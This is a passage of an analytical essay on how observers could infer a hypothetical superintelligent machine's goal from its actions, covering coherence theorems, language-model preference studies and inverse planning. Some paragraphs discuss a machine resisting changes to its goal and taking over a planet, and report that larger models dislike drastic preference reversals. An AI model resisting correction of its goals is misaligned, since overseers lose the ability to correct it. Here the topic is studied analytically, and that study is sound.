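However, it is hard to apply to the planet. The researchers knew the goal because they had set it, and they could test each ability separately. The observers could estimate the machine's abilities from its best mines and fastest smelters. But if it made far less product than it could, they would have to decide whether it was using only part of its ability to pursue the product or all of it to pursue something else.

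### Missing cheese, black holes and fussy goals

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue, partly from cases involving mice, that no measure of this kind can be objective. They think such a measure shows only how well a formal model fits the system it is supposed to describe.

In a maze that contains no cheese, every route is equally good for obtaining cheese, so by this standard a mouse searching desperately for cheese behaves no differently from one wandering at random. MacDermott and colleagues had already proved that a system always scores zero for a goal it can't affect, which blocks the conclusion that the mouse has the goal of obtaining cheese however it behaves. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge the proof in a footnote, but they point out that zero is then also the highest score any behaviour could get, so the two mice still tie. The fraction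 that Everitt and colleagues use doesn't separate them either, because it becomes zero divided by zero. The sensible response is to treat the score as a measure of evidence, as MacDermott and colleagues recommend. A maze without cheese provides no evidence about whether a mouse wants cheese, just as a planet without gold would provide none about whether the machine wants gold.

The next mouse is near a black hole and will fall in whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard say that whether the proof covers this case depends on how we set up the model, since the mouse's choices do lead to different states. In the simplest version, the definition gives the answer without the proof. If every policy has the same result, the most random policy that achieves it is random choice, which can't predict better than itself, so the mouse scores zero. If we suppose instead that the mouse wants to fall in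 as soon as possible, its route matters and it can score above zero. The measure gives a clear answer in each version, but somebody has to decide which version to use.

Their objection about how finely to specify a goal is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, any food, or an end to its hunger. It might want the cheese now or want to save it for later. The machine might likewise want as much product as possible, only product above a certain purity, or only product on this planet. If all its product is pure enough and on this planet, these goals predict its behaviour equally well and get the same score. MacDermott and colleagues do not claim to solve this problem, and they warn that choosing coarse or fine measurements can change the result.

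Rajcic and Søgaard argue that working out optimal behaviour quickly becomes impractical when agents compete. If two mice want the same cheese, the best move for each depends on what it expects the other to do, and a mouse that walks away from the cheese may be bluffing. The machine's defences suggest that it expects rivals, so its best plan may depend on agents that the observers have never seen.

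*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues more broadly that anything with outputs can look goal-directed, including a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees and a rock whose goal is to convince everyone that it is a rock. Dismissing these goals as meaningless requires a further principle, such as usefulness, and the paper argues that the choice of principle is arbitrary. Dennett's defenders could reply that something can depend on a frame of reference and still be real. A train's speed depends on what we measure it against, but it is still a fact about the train. However, physicists have exact rules for converting a speed from one frame to another, and none of these accounts has comparable rules for goals. Besides settling in advance what to measure, the observers' best protection against an arbitrary choice is to check whether the same goal ranks highest under several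 reasonable ones.

### Goals as causes

A realist thinks that focusing on prediction leaves out what causes the behaviour. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) describes having a goal as having a mental state that steers behaviour towards whatever is likely to achieve that goal. For example, someone whose goal is to run the Boston marathon without injury will go for practice runs but lengthen them only gradually. On this view, the goal helps cause the training. A person who did the same runs for some other reason would have a different goal, even if no observer could tell.

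Dennett agreed that the brain may well contain structures that correspond to beliefs and desires, but he regarded this as a separate scientific hypothesis. He took it seriously mainly because an intelligent creature has to deal with so many situations. A machine with only 100 yes-or-no sensors could receive more than 10^30 combinations of readings. It couldn't store a response to each, so it has to work out its responses from something more compact. A stored description of what it wants would be an obvious candidate.

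Rajcic and Søgaard cite research suggesting that mice track their progress through a task and can reach a goal without representing it explicitly. They also imagine a mouse that looks only for something yellow, and so finds cheese. Cheese is its goal partly because of what the maze contains. Similarly, the machine might be searching for anything with a certain density, in which case nothing inside it would represent the product itself.

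An experiment by Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, shows where the two sides might disagree. They told a language model to cross a small grid to a goal square. Some of the grids contained a key but no door, so the key was useless. The model reached the square in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17%, and three quarters of its mistaken moves were towards the key. Someone who follows Dennett would accept that the model wanted the key if assuming a weak desire for keys improved predictions of its moves. A realist would want to know what caused the detours, which could be a state that represents keys as worth having or a habit that aims at nothing. Arghal and colleagues also examined the model's internal states, partly because it can be hard to tell a lack of ability from a lack of interest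 by behaviour alone.

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define an agent, without referring to mental states, as a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects. They say their definition may be read as an alternative to the intentional stance or as an elaboration of it. The definition is closer to realism than the measures described so far, because it concerns what a system would do as well as what it does. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't be any bigger if the pipe were wider.

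The main example is a mouse on ice, in the middle of a row of three squares. It moves in the direction it chooses 75% of the time and slips the other way 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and if it chooses left, 30%. If the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse goes the wrong way 75% of the time, a mouse that wants the cheese and has learned about the change will start choosing left in order to slide right, while a mouse that simply likes turning right will keep choosing right.

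The same method can show that the mouse cares about its position only as a means of getting the cheese. If the experimenters arrange for the mouse to get the cheese equally often wherever it ends up, it will stop adjusting its behavior to the ice.

A thermostat fails this test, although Dennett granted it a few very basic beliefs and desires. If someone replaces its heater with a cooler, it will still switch the device on when the room is cold, making the room colder. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues treat the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. They say the same about many trained AI systems. The training process would have produced a different policy in a different environment, but a finished policy that no longer learns generally wouldn't adapt.

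To guarantee that this method identifies agents correctly, Kenton and colleagues have to assume that experimenters can change how any part of the world responds to any other, and that the agents learn of each change and respond as well as possible. MacDermott and colleagues add that somebody must first label by hand which variables describe events and which describe the rules behind them. So this definition also depends partly on the observer's choices.

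### What the dispute changes on the planet

Both sides would have the observers look for cases where the machine's actions stop having their usual effects. For example, volcanic dust might block so much sunlight that building more solar collectors no longer provides much energy. If the machine then switched to underground heat, Dennett would count this as a successful prediction, Kenton and colleagues as the mark of an agent, and a stricter realist as good evidence of an inner cause.

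The two sides also disagree less than they seem to about cases where two goals fit the evidence equally well. Suppose the machine has made six billion tonnes of product, and observers can't tell whether it wants to make as much as possible or exactly ten billion tonnes. The two goals predict different behavior once the heap reaches ten billion, and Dennett counts what the machine would do then as part of the pattern. On his account, as on the realist's, the observers simply don't know yet which goal it has. He would deny that there was a fact about this only if the two goals were about equally good at predicting what the machine would do in every situation, including those that never arise. Distant observers will hardly ever be able to show that, so they should treat nearly all their uncertainty about the goal as ignorance.

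The definition in *Discovering Agents* matters more in practice, because it allows that the goal may belong to someone else. If the machine is carrying out a fixed policy that its builders or a training process gave it, the agent is the machine together with whatever produced it. Observers should then expect it to fail when conditions change in ways its makers did not foresee, and they should want to know whether the makers are still around to correct it. If the machine adapts to new conditions by itself, it counts as an agent in its own right, though it may still be pursuing exactly what its builders wanted.

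The disagreement does matter when the machine's behaviour is inconsistent. Suppose the northern factories keep adding to the heap while the southern ones keep melting it down for parts, and this continues whatever the observers see happen to either group. A strong realist would say that the machine still has a definite goal that its behaviour hasn't revealed. Dennett thought that when people seem to contradict or deceive themselves, there may be no fact about exactly what they believe or want. If he was right, the observers could know everything about such a machine and still have no single goal to report.

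## Would a superintelligence have one stable goal at all?

A machine whose southern factories melt down what its northern factories have made is wasting effort. Many writers on AI expect a superintelligence to notice and eliminate such waste until all its choices fit one consistent set of preferences. If they are right, observers can at least assume that there is a single goal to find. The usual argument starts with an agent that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

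### A machine that pays to go in circles

Suppose the machine can put its factories on the coast, in the highlands or in orbit. It prefers the highlands to the coast, orbit to the highlands, and the coast to orbit. Each move uses up a million tonnes of metal, and each preference is strong enough that the machine moves anyway. It starts on the coast with 90 million tonnes. It moves the factories to the highlands, then into orbit, then back to the coast, which leaves it with 87 million tonnes and the layout it started with. After thirty of these rounds, it has no metal left and the factories are back on the coast.

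Philosophers call this a money pump, because in the usual version a trader offers the swaps and keeps the payments. Gustafsson (2022) argues that money pumps can support every axiom of expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty. A machine that plans ahead might foresee that the swaps would lead in a circle and stay on the coast, so philosophers look for money pumps that would work even on an agent that knew every offer in advance.

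In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) reconstructs the argument that people in AI safety draw from this. Whatever an agent cares about, it does best by giving those things consistent numerical values and maximising the expected total. A superintelligence would not keep making choices that leave it worse off by its own standards, so it would act as if it had a utility function.

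The mathematics behind this comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who proved in the 1940s that an agent has a utility function of the right kind if its preferences meet four conditions:

- Completeness: given any two prospects, the agent prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers X to Z. The circling machine breaks this condition.
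- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble on X to the same gamble on Y, when whatever it gets on losing is the same in both.
- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good to it as Y.

When all four hold, there is a function u such that the agent prefers gamble L to gamble M exactly when

E[u(L)] > E[u(M)].

The machine's preferences between gambles also determine the values of u. Suppose it is indifferent between a guaranteed heap of two billion tonnes and a gamble with a 70% chance of three billion and a 30% chance of one billion. If we set u to 0 for one billion tonnes and 1 for three billion, then u is 0.7 for two billion. The machine should therefore prefer a guaranteed two billion to an even chance of three billion or one billion, which has an expected u of only 0.5.

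The theorem does not restrict what the utility function can be about or require the agent to keep it for any length of time, and both omissions matter for an AI that reshapes a planet.

### Any behaviour maximises something

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that having a utility function doesn't rule out any behaviour. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains that whatever an agent has done, it could have a utility function that ranks that exact history above every other. A theorist used the same method to find a goal for every robot. The circling machine's utility function could assign 1 to the history in which it moves from coast to highlands to orbit until the metal runs out, and 0 to every other history. Ending with an empty store would then be no loss, because that history has the highest utility.

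Defenders can answer that few people had such utility functions in mind. If the machine cares about how the planet ends up, and not about the route, then moving in circles does set it back. But this premise isn't part of the theorem, so it needs its own support. One reason to accept it is that people tend to train AI systems by rewarding results. Nobody knows how the builders of this machine trained it, but the five stages are some evidence that it cares about the outcome, since each leaves something that a later one could use.

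Grace accepts that coherence is compatible with any behaviour, but thinks it still pushes agents towards pursuing outcomes. An agent with ordinary, muddled preferences loses things it cares about, so it has a reason to make those preferences consistent. The circling machine could do this by reversing any one of its three preferences. It will settle in orbit if it reverses its preference for the coast over orbit, in the highlands if it reverses orbit over the highlands, and on the coast, where it started, if it reverses the highlands over the coast. Grace's argument gives observers a reason to expect the machine to stop moving, but to predict where, they would have to know which preference it reversed.

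### Missing preferences

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) attacked a different step. Writers on AI safety often cite theorems that supposedly show that an agent is liable to pursue a strategy worse than another it could have followed, unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. Thornley says that no such theorem exists. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent that meets their conditions can be represented this way, but they didn't prove that an agent that breaks one will lose anything. Money-pump arguments are meant to show such a loss, but they depend on further assumptions about how the agent chooses, and he thinks a crucial one is probably false.

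He mainly disputes completeness. Suppose the machine prefers a heap of 11 million tonnes to one of 10 million, but has no preference between the answer to a certain calculation and either heap. This differs from indifference, because a machine that was indifferent between the answer and the smaller heap would have to prefer the larger heap to the answer.

A trader might try to exploit this gap in the machine's preferences. The machine starts with 11 million tonnes, swaps them for the answer, and then swaps the answer for 10 million tonnes, each time because it doesn't prefer what it has to what it is offered. It ends up with a million tonnes less than it started with. Thornley replies that the machine can protect itself by never taking an option worse than one it has already turned down. Having given up 11 million tonnes, it refuses the 10 million and keeps the answer. It loses nothing by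 its own standards and still has no preference between answers and heaps.

Thornley's rule gives an agent without a preference a reason to refuse the trader's next swap, though some defenders insist that it has none. Others think a powerful and useful system is unlikely to have gaps in its preferences, and want to see a realistic example of one that does. Thornley seems to be right about the theorems, which leaves the more modest claim that a superintelligence won't keep giving up resources for nothing once it can see that it is doing so. That makes circles of losing trades unlikely, but a machine could still have gaps in its preferences, and observers could easily misread it. If they arrived after the first swap and saw the machine refuse 10 million tonnes, they would conclude that it valued the answer more, when it was only following its rule.

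### What language models say they prefer

Researchers have also looked for consistent preferences in existing AI systems. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes drawn from a set of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. The models had to say which they preferred and could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers repeated the questions with the order reversed, then looked for utilities that would explain the answers:

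P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)).

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is the variance of that utility, and Φ is the function that turns distances on a bell curve into probabilities. If two outcomes' averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose the one with the higher average about 84% of the time.

Such utilities predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Circular preferences among three outcomes fell below 1% in the largest models, whereas random answers would produce them 25% of the time. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. Larger models also seemed to value some things as means to other ends. In 20 small scenarios, their utilities for the starting situations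 matched the chances of reaching a good ending more closely than smaller models' did, and the match disappeared when the researchers made those chances unrealistic.

One result points the other way. GPT-4o's choices between $1,000 now and a larger sum later fitted a hyperbolic curve, in which the value of a delayed reward falls steeply at first and then more slowly, and this pattern was clearer in larger models. Hyperbolic discounting can make an agent reverse its own plans. For example, an agent that divides each sum by one plus the delay in months will take $1,000 today over $1,500 next month, because the later sum is worth only $750 to it now. If both payments are a year further off, they are worth about $77 and $107, so the agent plans to wait for the larger one, but when the year is up it will take the $1,000 instead.

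The design also limits what the results can show. A model that may answer only "A" or "B" can't report that it has no preference, so the experiment can't easily distinguish complete preferences from Thornley's gaps. A consistent ranking may also belong to a character the model is playing rather than to the model itself. When Mazeika and colleagues used the same method on a model that was imitating American politicians, the resulting utilities divided clearly between left and right. Even if a ranking does guide a model's choices between sentences, it may not guide its actions over a thousand years of running mines.

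### The hot mess hypothesis

Sohl-Dickstein (2023), a machine-learning researcher, proposed that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. He pointed out that people are cleverer than any other animal but constantly undermine their own plans. He recruited 14 scientists. Some listed 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models, five ranked the list by intelligence, and six ranked it by coherence, meaning how well a single fixed goal would explain each entry's behaviour. Within each category, the entries that one group ranked as more intelligent were the ones the other group ranked as less coherent.

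Sohl-Dickstein called this a pilot study and listed several weaknesses. The judges disagreed widely about coherence. Clever creatures might also look incoherent only because we can't follow their reasons, and sufficiently intelligent ones might use their intelligence to become more coherent. A less coherent agent also isn't necessarily less effective. He suggested estimating effectiveness by multiplying an agent's total ability by the fraction it applies coherently. An agent with an ability of 10 that applies 80% of it coherently would score 8, and one with an ability of 1,000 that applies 10% would score 100. A superintelligence could therefore apply only a small part of its ability coherently and still take over a planet.

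Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, who include Sohl-Dickstein, replaced the judges with a measurement. They gave AI models the same task at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the average result falls from the target, and variance is how much the results scatter around that average. The team uses "error-incoherence" to mean the share of total error that comes from variance. If a model's program passes a test in 18 of 30 runs, the error is 0.4, of which 0.16 comes from bias and 0.24 from variance, so the error-incoherence is 60%. A model that failed in every run would have an error-incoherence of zero.

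The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on exam questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. Scatter made up a larger share of the models' error when they reasoned longer or took more actions. This held even when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The effect of model size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall, and their errors on easy questions were more consistent. On the hardest questions, scatter tended to make up a larger share of the error in larger models, but that trend was noisy.

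In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step to the lowest point of a mathematical bowl. As network size increased, bias fell faster than variance. They take this to mean that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

Critics questioned both the measure and the conclusions. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* points out that a model with a variance of one thousandth and a bias of one millionth would count as extremely incoherent, although it hardly ever goes wrong. The same happens in the example of the program, because error-incoherence on a single test always equals the pass rate, so a program that passes 99% of the time is rated 99% incoherent. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that the effect of reasoning length may come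 from the questions, since longer reasoning can make more of the possible answers look plausible. One of the "Hot Mess" paper's authors agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated what the results meant for superintelligence. Sohl-Dickstein still thinks that measured trends will predict such systems' failures better than thought experiments will.

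Even if the trends continue, they may not make a superintelligence aimless. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several answers divided the variance by the number of answers, so averaging 32 leaves about 3% of it. They warn that this is often impractical in the real world, where a system can't undo its actions. But a superintelligence with a planet full of computers could compare thousands of plans before acting. The team also expects that if the training objective itself is wrong, the resulting errors will dominate as models become more capable. A machine trained by mistake to stockpile a useless product might therefore do so very consistently.

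The observers can't calculate bias because they don't know the target, but they can measure scatter by comparing the machine's actions at similar ore fields. Wide scatter would suggest that the machine is either incoherent or deliberately random. A machine that expected an attack might place its defences unpredictably, and a commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* notes that the best strategy in many games is to randomise.

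Completing five stages of a project on this scale is also evidence against a very unstable goal. Another commenter in the same discussion imagines an agent that picks an objective at random and pursues it competently. If the agent keeps forgetting its objective, it will keep picking new ones and make little progress.

### Several ends at once

A superintelligence could pursue more than one thing and still be consistent. If it always trades copper against glass at the same rate, such as three tonnes of copper for one tonne of glass, a single utility function covers both. Observers would then see a heap of each, and when glass became harder to make, they would see the machine shift towards copper everywhere.

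But different parts of the machine might use different rates. Suppose the northern factories will give up five tonnes of copper to make one more tonne of glass, while the southern ones could make that tonne by giving up only two. If the north made one tonne less glass and the south one tonne more, the planet would have just as much glass and three more tonnes of copper. A machine with a single goal that included copper and glass would make that change unless moving the materials used up too many resources. If it passes up such gains for centuries, its parts probably have different preferences.

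Internal conflict need not make a superintelligence weak. A commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* argues that an agent may reasonably tolerate some internal conflict, because removing it takes effort that could go into the agent's work. The commenter also thinks agents with unlimited ambitions have more reason to resolve their conflicts early. Observers should therefore be more surprised to find old, wasteful conflicts in a machine that is trying to fill the planet with something than in one that is trying to make only a small amount of it.

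### Many machines and nobody's goal

An apparently single machine may be thousands of machines with different goals. The philosopher of biology Samir Okasha says that an organism needs "unity of purpose" for us to treat it as an agent, meaning that its parts must work towards the same overall goal. Genes that spread even though they harm the body carrying them weaken that unity. Rival machines sharing a planet might lack it entirely.

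The biggest heap might then not be any machine's goal. Suppose one machine wants copper, another wants glass, and both dump their slag in the same valleys. The slag would grow faster than either product and would soon start growing again after any interruption. Observers might well conclude that the goal was to make slag, though neither machine values it. The product of the fifth stage could even be spent ammunition.

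Observers might see signs of rivalry, such as defences that point at neighbouring factories as well as at the sky, power lines that stop at a border, and two smelters where one would do. They would learn more from a disaster. If an eruption wrecked one region, a machine whose parts shared the same goals would repair it or move its work elsewhere, whereas rivals would be more likely to seize the region's ore. Neither response is conclusive, because allies may help each other for payment and a single machine may decide that a ruined region isn't worth repairing. If the rivals kept to a bargain, the planet might look like the work of one machine with several goals, and for most predictions observers could treat them as one machine until the bargain broke down.

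### A goal that changes midway

The machine's goal may also have changed over time. Its builders might have changed their instructions, or it might have revised its goal as it learned more. A capable machine would usually resist such changes, because almost any goal is more likely to be achieved if the machine keeps it. Mazeika and colleagues found a faint parallel in language models. When they described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed, larger models more strongly disliked the more drastic reversals. But they say this doesn't show that present models actively resist such changes.

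A change of goal would show up mainly as preparations that the machine later left unused. Suppose it spends three centuries refining nickel and building presses to shape it, then abandons the presses and starts heaping copper. If copper had been the goal all along, the work on nickel would have wasted time and resources. If the machine had planned from the start to collect ten billion tonnes of nickel and then as much copper as possible, it would have stopped building presses well before it had all the nickel it wanted, and it would have had copper mines ready by the time it switched.

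Observers can check this against their record of 1,000 digging choices. Describing a second goal would take another 200 bits, plus about 10 to say when the change happened. If the old goal now predicts no better than chance, encoding each choice with it takes about 5.4 bits, because the code assigns long strings to choices the goal predicts wrongly. With a new goal that is right 90% of the time, each choice takes 0.75 bits. Adding the second goal therefore makes the total description shorter once there are about 46 choices after the change.

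This works only if the two goals require different digging. If the machine switched from wanting copper to wanting calculations during the first stage, when both goals required the same mines, the observers' records would not show the change.

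## What can be inferred from a sequence of actions?

When two goals require different mines, every trip the machine makes to a mine is evidence about which goal it has. A method called inverse planning measures how strong that evidence is by working backward from an agent's actions to the goal that would have made them sensible.

### From actions to goals

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum developed the method in *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009) to explain how people guess each other's goals. They imagine a woman walking down a street who suddenly stops, turns and runs the other way. She may have changed her mind about where to go, she may have just finished an errand that nobody noticed, or she may be erratic.

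An observer who uses inverse planning starts by listing the candidate goals and giving each a probability. For every goal on the list, the observer works out how likely an agent with that goal would be to act in various ways. After watching what the agent really does, the observer updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions, surroundings) ∝ P(actions | goal, surroundings) × P(goal | surroundings).

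The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the observer has to rescale the results until they add up to 1.

The hard part is predicting what an agent with a given goal would do. Baker and colleagues assume that every move carries a penalty until the agent reaches its goal, and that longer moves carry larger penalties. The best plan is therefore the shortest route, but their model allows for agents that sometimes stray from it. The probability of each move is proportional to e^(βv), where v is minus the penalty the agent can expect if it makes that move, and β measures how reliably it picks the best one. The agent moves at random when β is zero and hardly ever makes a mistake when β is very high.

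Suppose a convoy of the machine's diggers leaves a depot, and the observers think it is heading for either the copper at site A or the nickel at site B. At each junction it can take the high road or the low road. The high road is always one unit shorter if the convoy is bound for A, and the two roads are equally long if it is bound for B. If β is 2.2, a convoy bound for A takes the high road with probability e^2.2 ÷ (e^2.2 + 1), or about 0.9, while one bound for B takes it with probability 0.5.

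The convoy takes the high road at five junctions in a row. Each choice is 1.8 times as likely under A as under B, so the likelihood ratio for all five is 1.8^5, or about 19. Observers who began with even odds should now be 95% sure of A. If they had begun by thinking B ten times as likely as A, they should be about 65% sure.

Suppose instead that the high road is the shorter way to both sites. Each choice of the high road then has a probability of 0.9 under either goal, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't change, however many junctions the convoy passes. This is called non-identifiability, which means that several goals fit all the evidence equally well and more evidence of the same kind can't distinguish between them. Because of instrumental convergence, much of the machine's early work probably fits several goals equally well.

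The answer also depends on how competent the observers think the convoy is. Suppose again that only a convoy bound for A has a reason to prefer the high road, but the convoy the observers are watching takes the low road at one of the five junctions. With a β of 2.2, the probability that it is bound for A drops from 95% to 68%. If the observers had assumed a nearly infallible convoy, with a β of 5, the same detour would reduce that probability to 17%. The more skill observers attribute to an agent, the more strongly an unexplained detour counts as evidence against the goal that seemed obvious.

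### Aliens in a maze

Baker and colleagues tested whether people reason this way. They showed 16 people short animations of figures, described as intelligent aliens, each moving across a grid towards a goal. Letters marked three possible goals, and a wall stood in the way. The animations paused partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was.

Goal A was in the upper right corner and goal B in the lower right. When the wall was solid, the shortest route to either goal led around the end of it, and the participants rated A and B about equally likely until the alien was past the wall. After one more step in either direction, most of them had decided which goal it wanted. When the wall had a gap in the middle, they began to doubt B while the alien was still on its way around, because an alien that wanted B would have gone straight through. Similarly, if a convoy drives around a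 marsh when a bridge leads directly to site B, the planet's observers could begin to doubt that B is its destination.

The researchers compared the ratings with several models. One assumed that each alien kept a single goal, another that its goal might change on the way, and another that it might visit a subgoal first. A cruder rule used only the alien's last move. The model with changing goals matched the ratings best. In its best-fitting version, the chance of a change after each move was 25%, so old evidence quickly lost weight. That may suit people who watch aliens wander for a dozen moves, but for a machine that has worked on one project for centuries, it would give almost no weight to most of the record.

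The experiment measured how people guess goals, so it doesn't show how often such guesses are right. It also gave the participants a complete list of possible goals, while the planet's observers have to write their own. If the true goal is missing from their list, Bayes' rule will still divide all the probability among the goals that are on it. For example, if the convoy is going to an unnoticed tin deposit just beyond site A, the observers will still be 95% sure after its five turns that the goal is copper.

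### How soon a route reveals its destination

To find out how often such guesses are right, researchers need agents whose goals they know. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated pedestrians, each walking to one of 24 destinations, such as a place to eat or attend a class. Each pedestrian had lasting preferences and beliefs, some of them false, about which places were open. The researchers trained a neural network to predict the destination from part of the route. The network could also use earlier walks by the same pedestrian.

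After a tenth of the route, the network's first choice was right 13.9% of the time. That is better than picking a place at random (about 4%), but hardly better than naming the place the pedestrian had visited most often (12.3%). Accuracy rose to 36.3% at the halfway point and 58.5% at nine tenths, but fell slightly, to 55.6%, when the network saw the whole route. Doering and colleagues attribute this drop to the network's design, which averaged over every step and had no signal that the walk had ended.

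A Bayesian inverse planner with a good model of how the pedestrians moved did much better on complete routes, where it was right 93.1% of the time. But it was right only 34.8% of the time at the halfway point, and it was still wrong in about a third of cases with a tenth of the route to go.

These pedestrians' goals were easier to infer than the machine's, because the list of possible destinations was complete and every walk was short and had a definite end. Observers on the planet don't know how much of the machine's process they have seen. If the heap is its goal, they have seen nearly everything they need to infer that, but if the heap is a stockpile for a sixth stage that will begin in ten thousand years, they may have seen only the first tenth of the process.

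### Working back to a reward function

A destination is a simple kind of goal. The machine may care about many things to different degrees, and observers would then want to know how much reward it gets from each. Inverse reinforcement learning works back from observed behaviour to the reward that would explain it. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) proposed using it to find out what a natural system is optimising, as well as to train machines by example. They assumed that the behaviour was optimal and described all the reward functions that would make it so. Their main difficulty was that many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour.

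Suppose the machine can mine either copper or nickel and always chooses copper. It might get five points for copper and one for nickel, or five for copper and 4.99 for nickel. It might even get zero points for everything, since every policy is then optimal.

Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward function under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. If rewards can range from 0 to 1, this rule assigns 1 to copper and 0 to nickel. This convention may be sensible for someone who wants a robot to copy the machine, but it gives observers no evidence that nickel has no value to the machine.

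### Paying for the factory instead of the product

Some differences between reward functions don't matter. Doubling every reward, for example, leaves the machine's preferences as they were, just as a change from metres to feet leaves the tallest building the tallest. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a less obvious change that also leaves the best policy alone. Choose any rule Φ that gives each state a number, called its potential, and then adjust the reward for moving from state s to state s′:

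new reward = old reward + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 by which the agent multiplies a reward for each step of delay. The adjustment adds reward when the agent enters a state with a high potential and subtracts reward when it leaves. Over a whole plan these changes cancel, except for a fixed amount that depends only on where the agent started. Every plan from the same starting point therefore gains or loses the same amount, so the adjustment doesn't change which plan is best.

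An example shows how much this can hide. Suppose the machine can either make a small batch of product by hand, worth 10 points, and then stop, or spend a year building a factory and then make a large batch worth 100 points. Making the large batch wears the factory out. If γ is 0.9, the factory plan is worth 0.9 × 100 = 90 points, so the machine builds the factory. Now let a working factory have a potential of 100 and everything else a potential of zero.

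| Step | Original reward | Reward after shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Building the factory | 0 | 90 |
| Using it to make the large batch | 100 | 0 |
| Leaving it idle for a year | 0 | −10 |
| Making the small batch by hand | 10 | 10 |

The original scheme gives points only for product, while the shaped scheme gives 90 points for the factory and none for the batch it produces. The factory plan is worth 90 points under both schemes, and the machine acts the same way in both. Under the shaped scheme, it uses the factory because it loses 10 points for each year the factory sits idle, and if it waited forever those losses would cancel all 90 points.

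The machine's builders might have used such a scheme. Engineers often add rewards to help a system learn faster, and Ng and colleagues describe how to build potentials from the distance to a goal or the subgoals reached so far. The builders could have rewarded the machine for every factory it built while wanting only the product.

Observers could still sometimes detect that a machine values factories for their own sake. If it earned 50 points a year for owning a factory, with no penalty for leaving it idle, it would keep the factory idle forever to avoid wearing it out. Ng and colleagues proved that, apart from rescaling, adding a difference in potential is the only change to a reward function guaranteed to preserve the best policy when nothing more is known about the environment.

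A change in the environment can also let observers distinguish some reward functions that previously produced the same behaviour. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch studied agents that deliberately keep some randomness in their choices. They showed that observers can recover such an agent's reward function, up to a constant, if they see it pursue the same rewards with two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments. Suppose the shaped rewards in the table are fixed numbers of points for each action, and one machine earns those points while another earns points only for product. The two would behave identically until floods began to sweep away every factory as soon as it was finished. The first machine would then go on building, because it would still earn 90 points each time, while the second would give up and work by hand.

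### Goals and mistakes

All of this assumes that the machine is good at achieving its goal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what happens without that assumption. They divide an agent into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into a policy and contains all the agent's skill, bias and stupidity. Observers have to infer both parts from the agent's behaviour alone.

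Even an observer who knew the machine's policy perfectly couldn't infer its goal from the policy alone, because for any policy and any reward function, some planner would produce that policy from that reward function. A machine that digs mines might want copper and plan well, or it might want forests and plan so badly that it digs mines instead.

Scientists usually deal with such a surplus of explanations by choosing the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails here, because some of the simplest explanations are absurd. They give three pairs of planner and reward function that fit any policy at all:

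- The planner ignores the reward function and always produces this policy, and the reward is zero everywhere. The agent wants nothing.
- The planner takes whichever action pays most immediately, and the agent gets 1 point for doing what the policy prescribes and 0 for anything else. It wants to do exactly what it does.
- The planner takes whichever action pays least, and the agent gets −1 point for doing what the policy prescribes and 0 for anything else. It hates everything it does and always makes the worst choice.

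These pairs are simple because each needs little more than a description of the policy. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the policy, so no pair can be much shorter than these three. A pair that people would find reasonable must contain more, because it also has to specify which parts of the behaviour are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. To specify how much someone really wants chocolate, we would have to specify how much the digits changed the price they would pay.

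If a reasonable explanation of a machine's behaviour combines a goal with a way of planning, reversing both gives another explanation that fits the same behaviour and is about as simple. For example, a machine that plans brilliantly to make as much of its product as possible would behave the same way as one whose goal is to make as little as possible but which plans brilliantly for the opposite of its goal.

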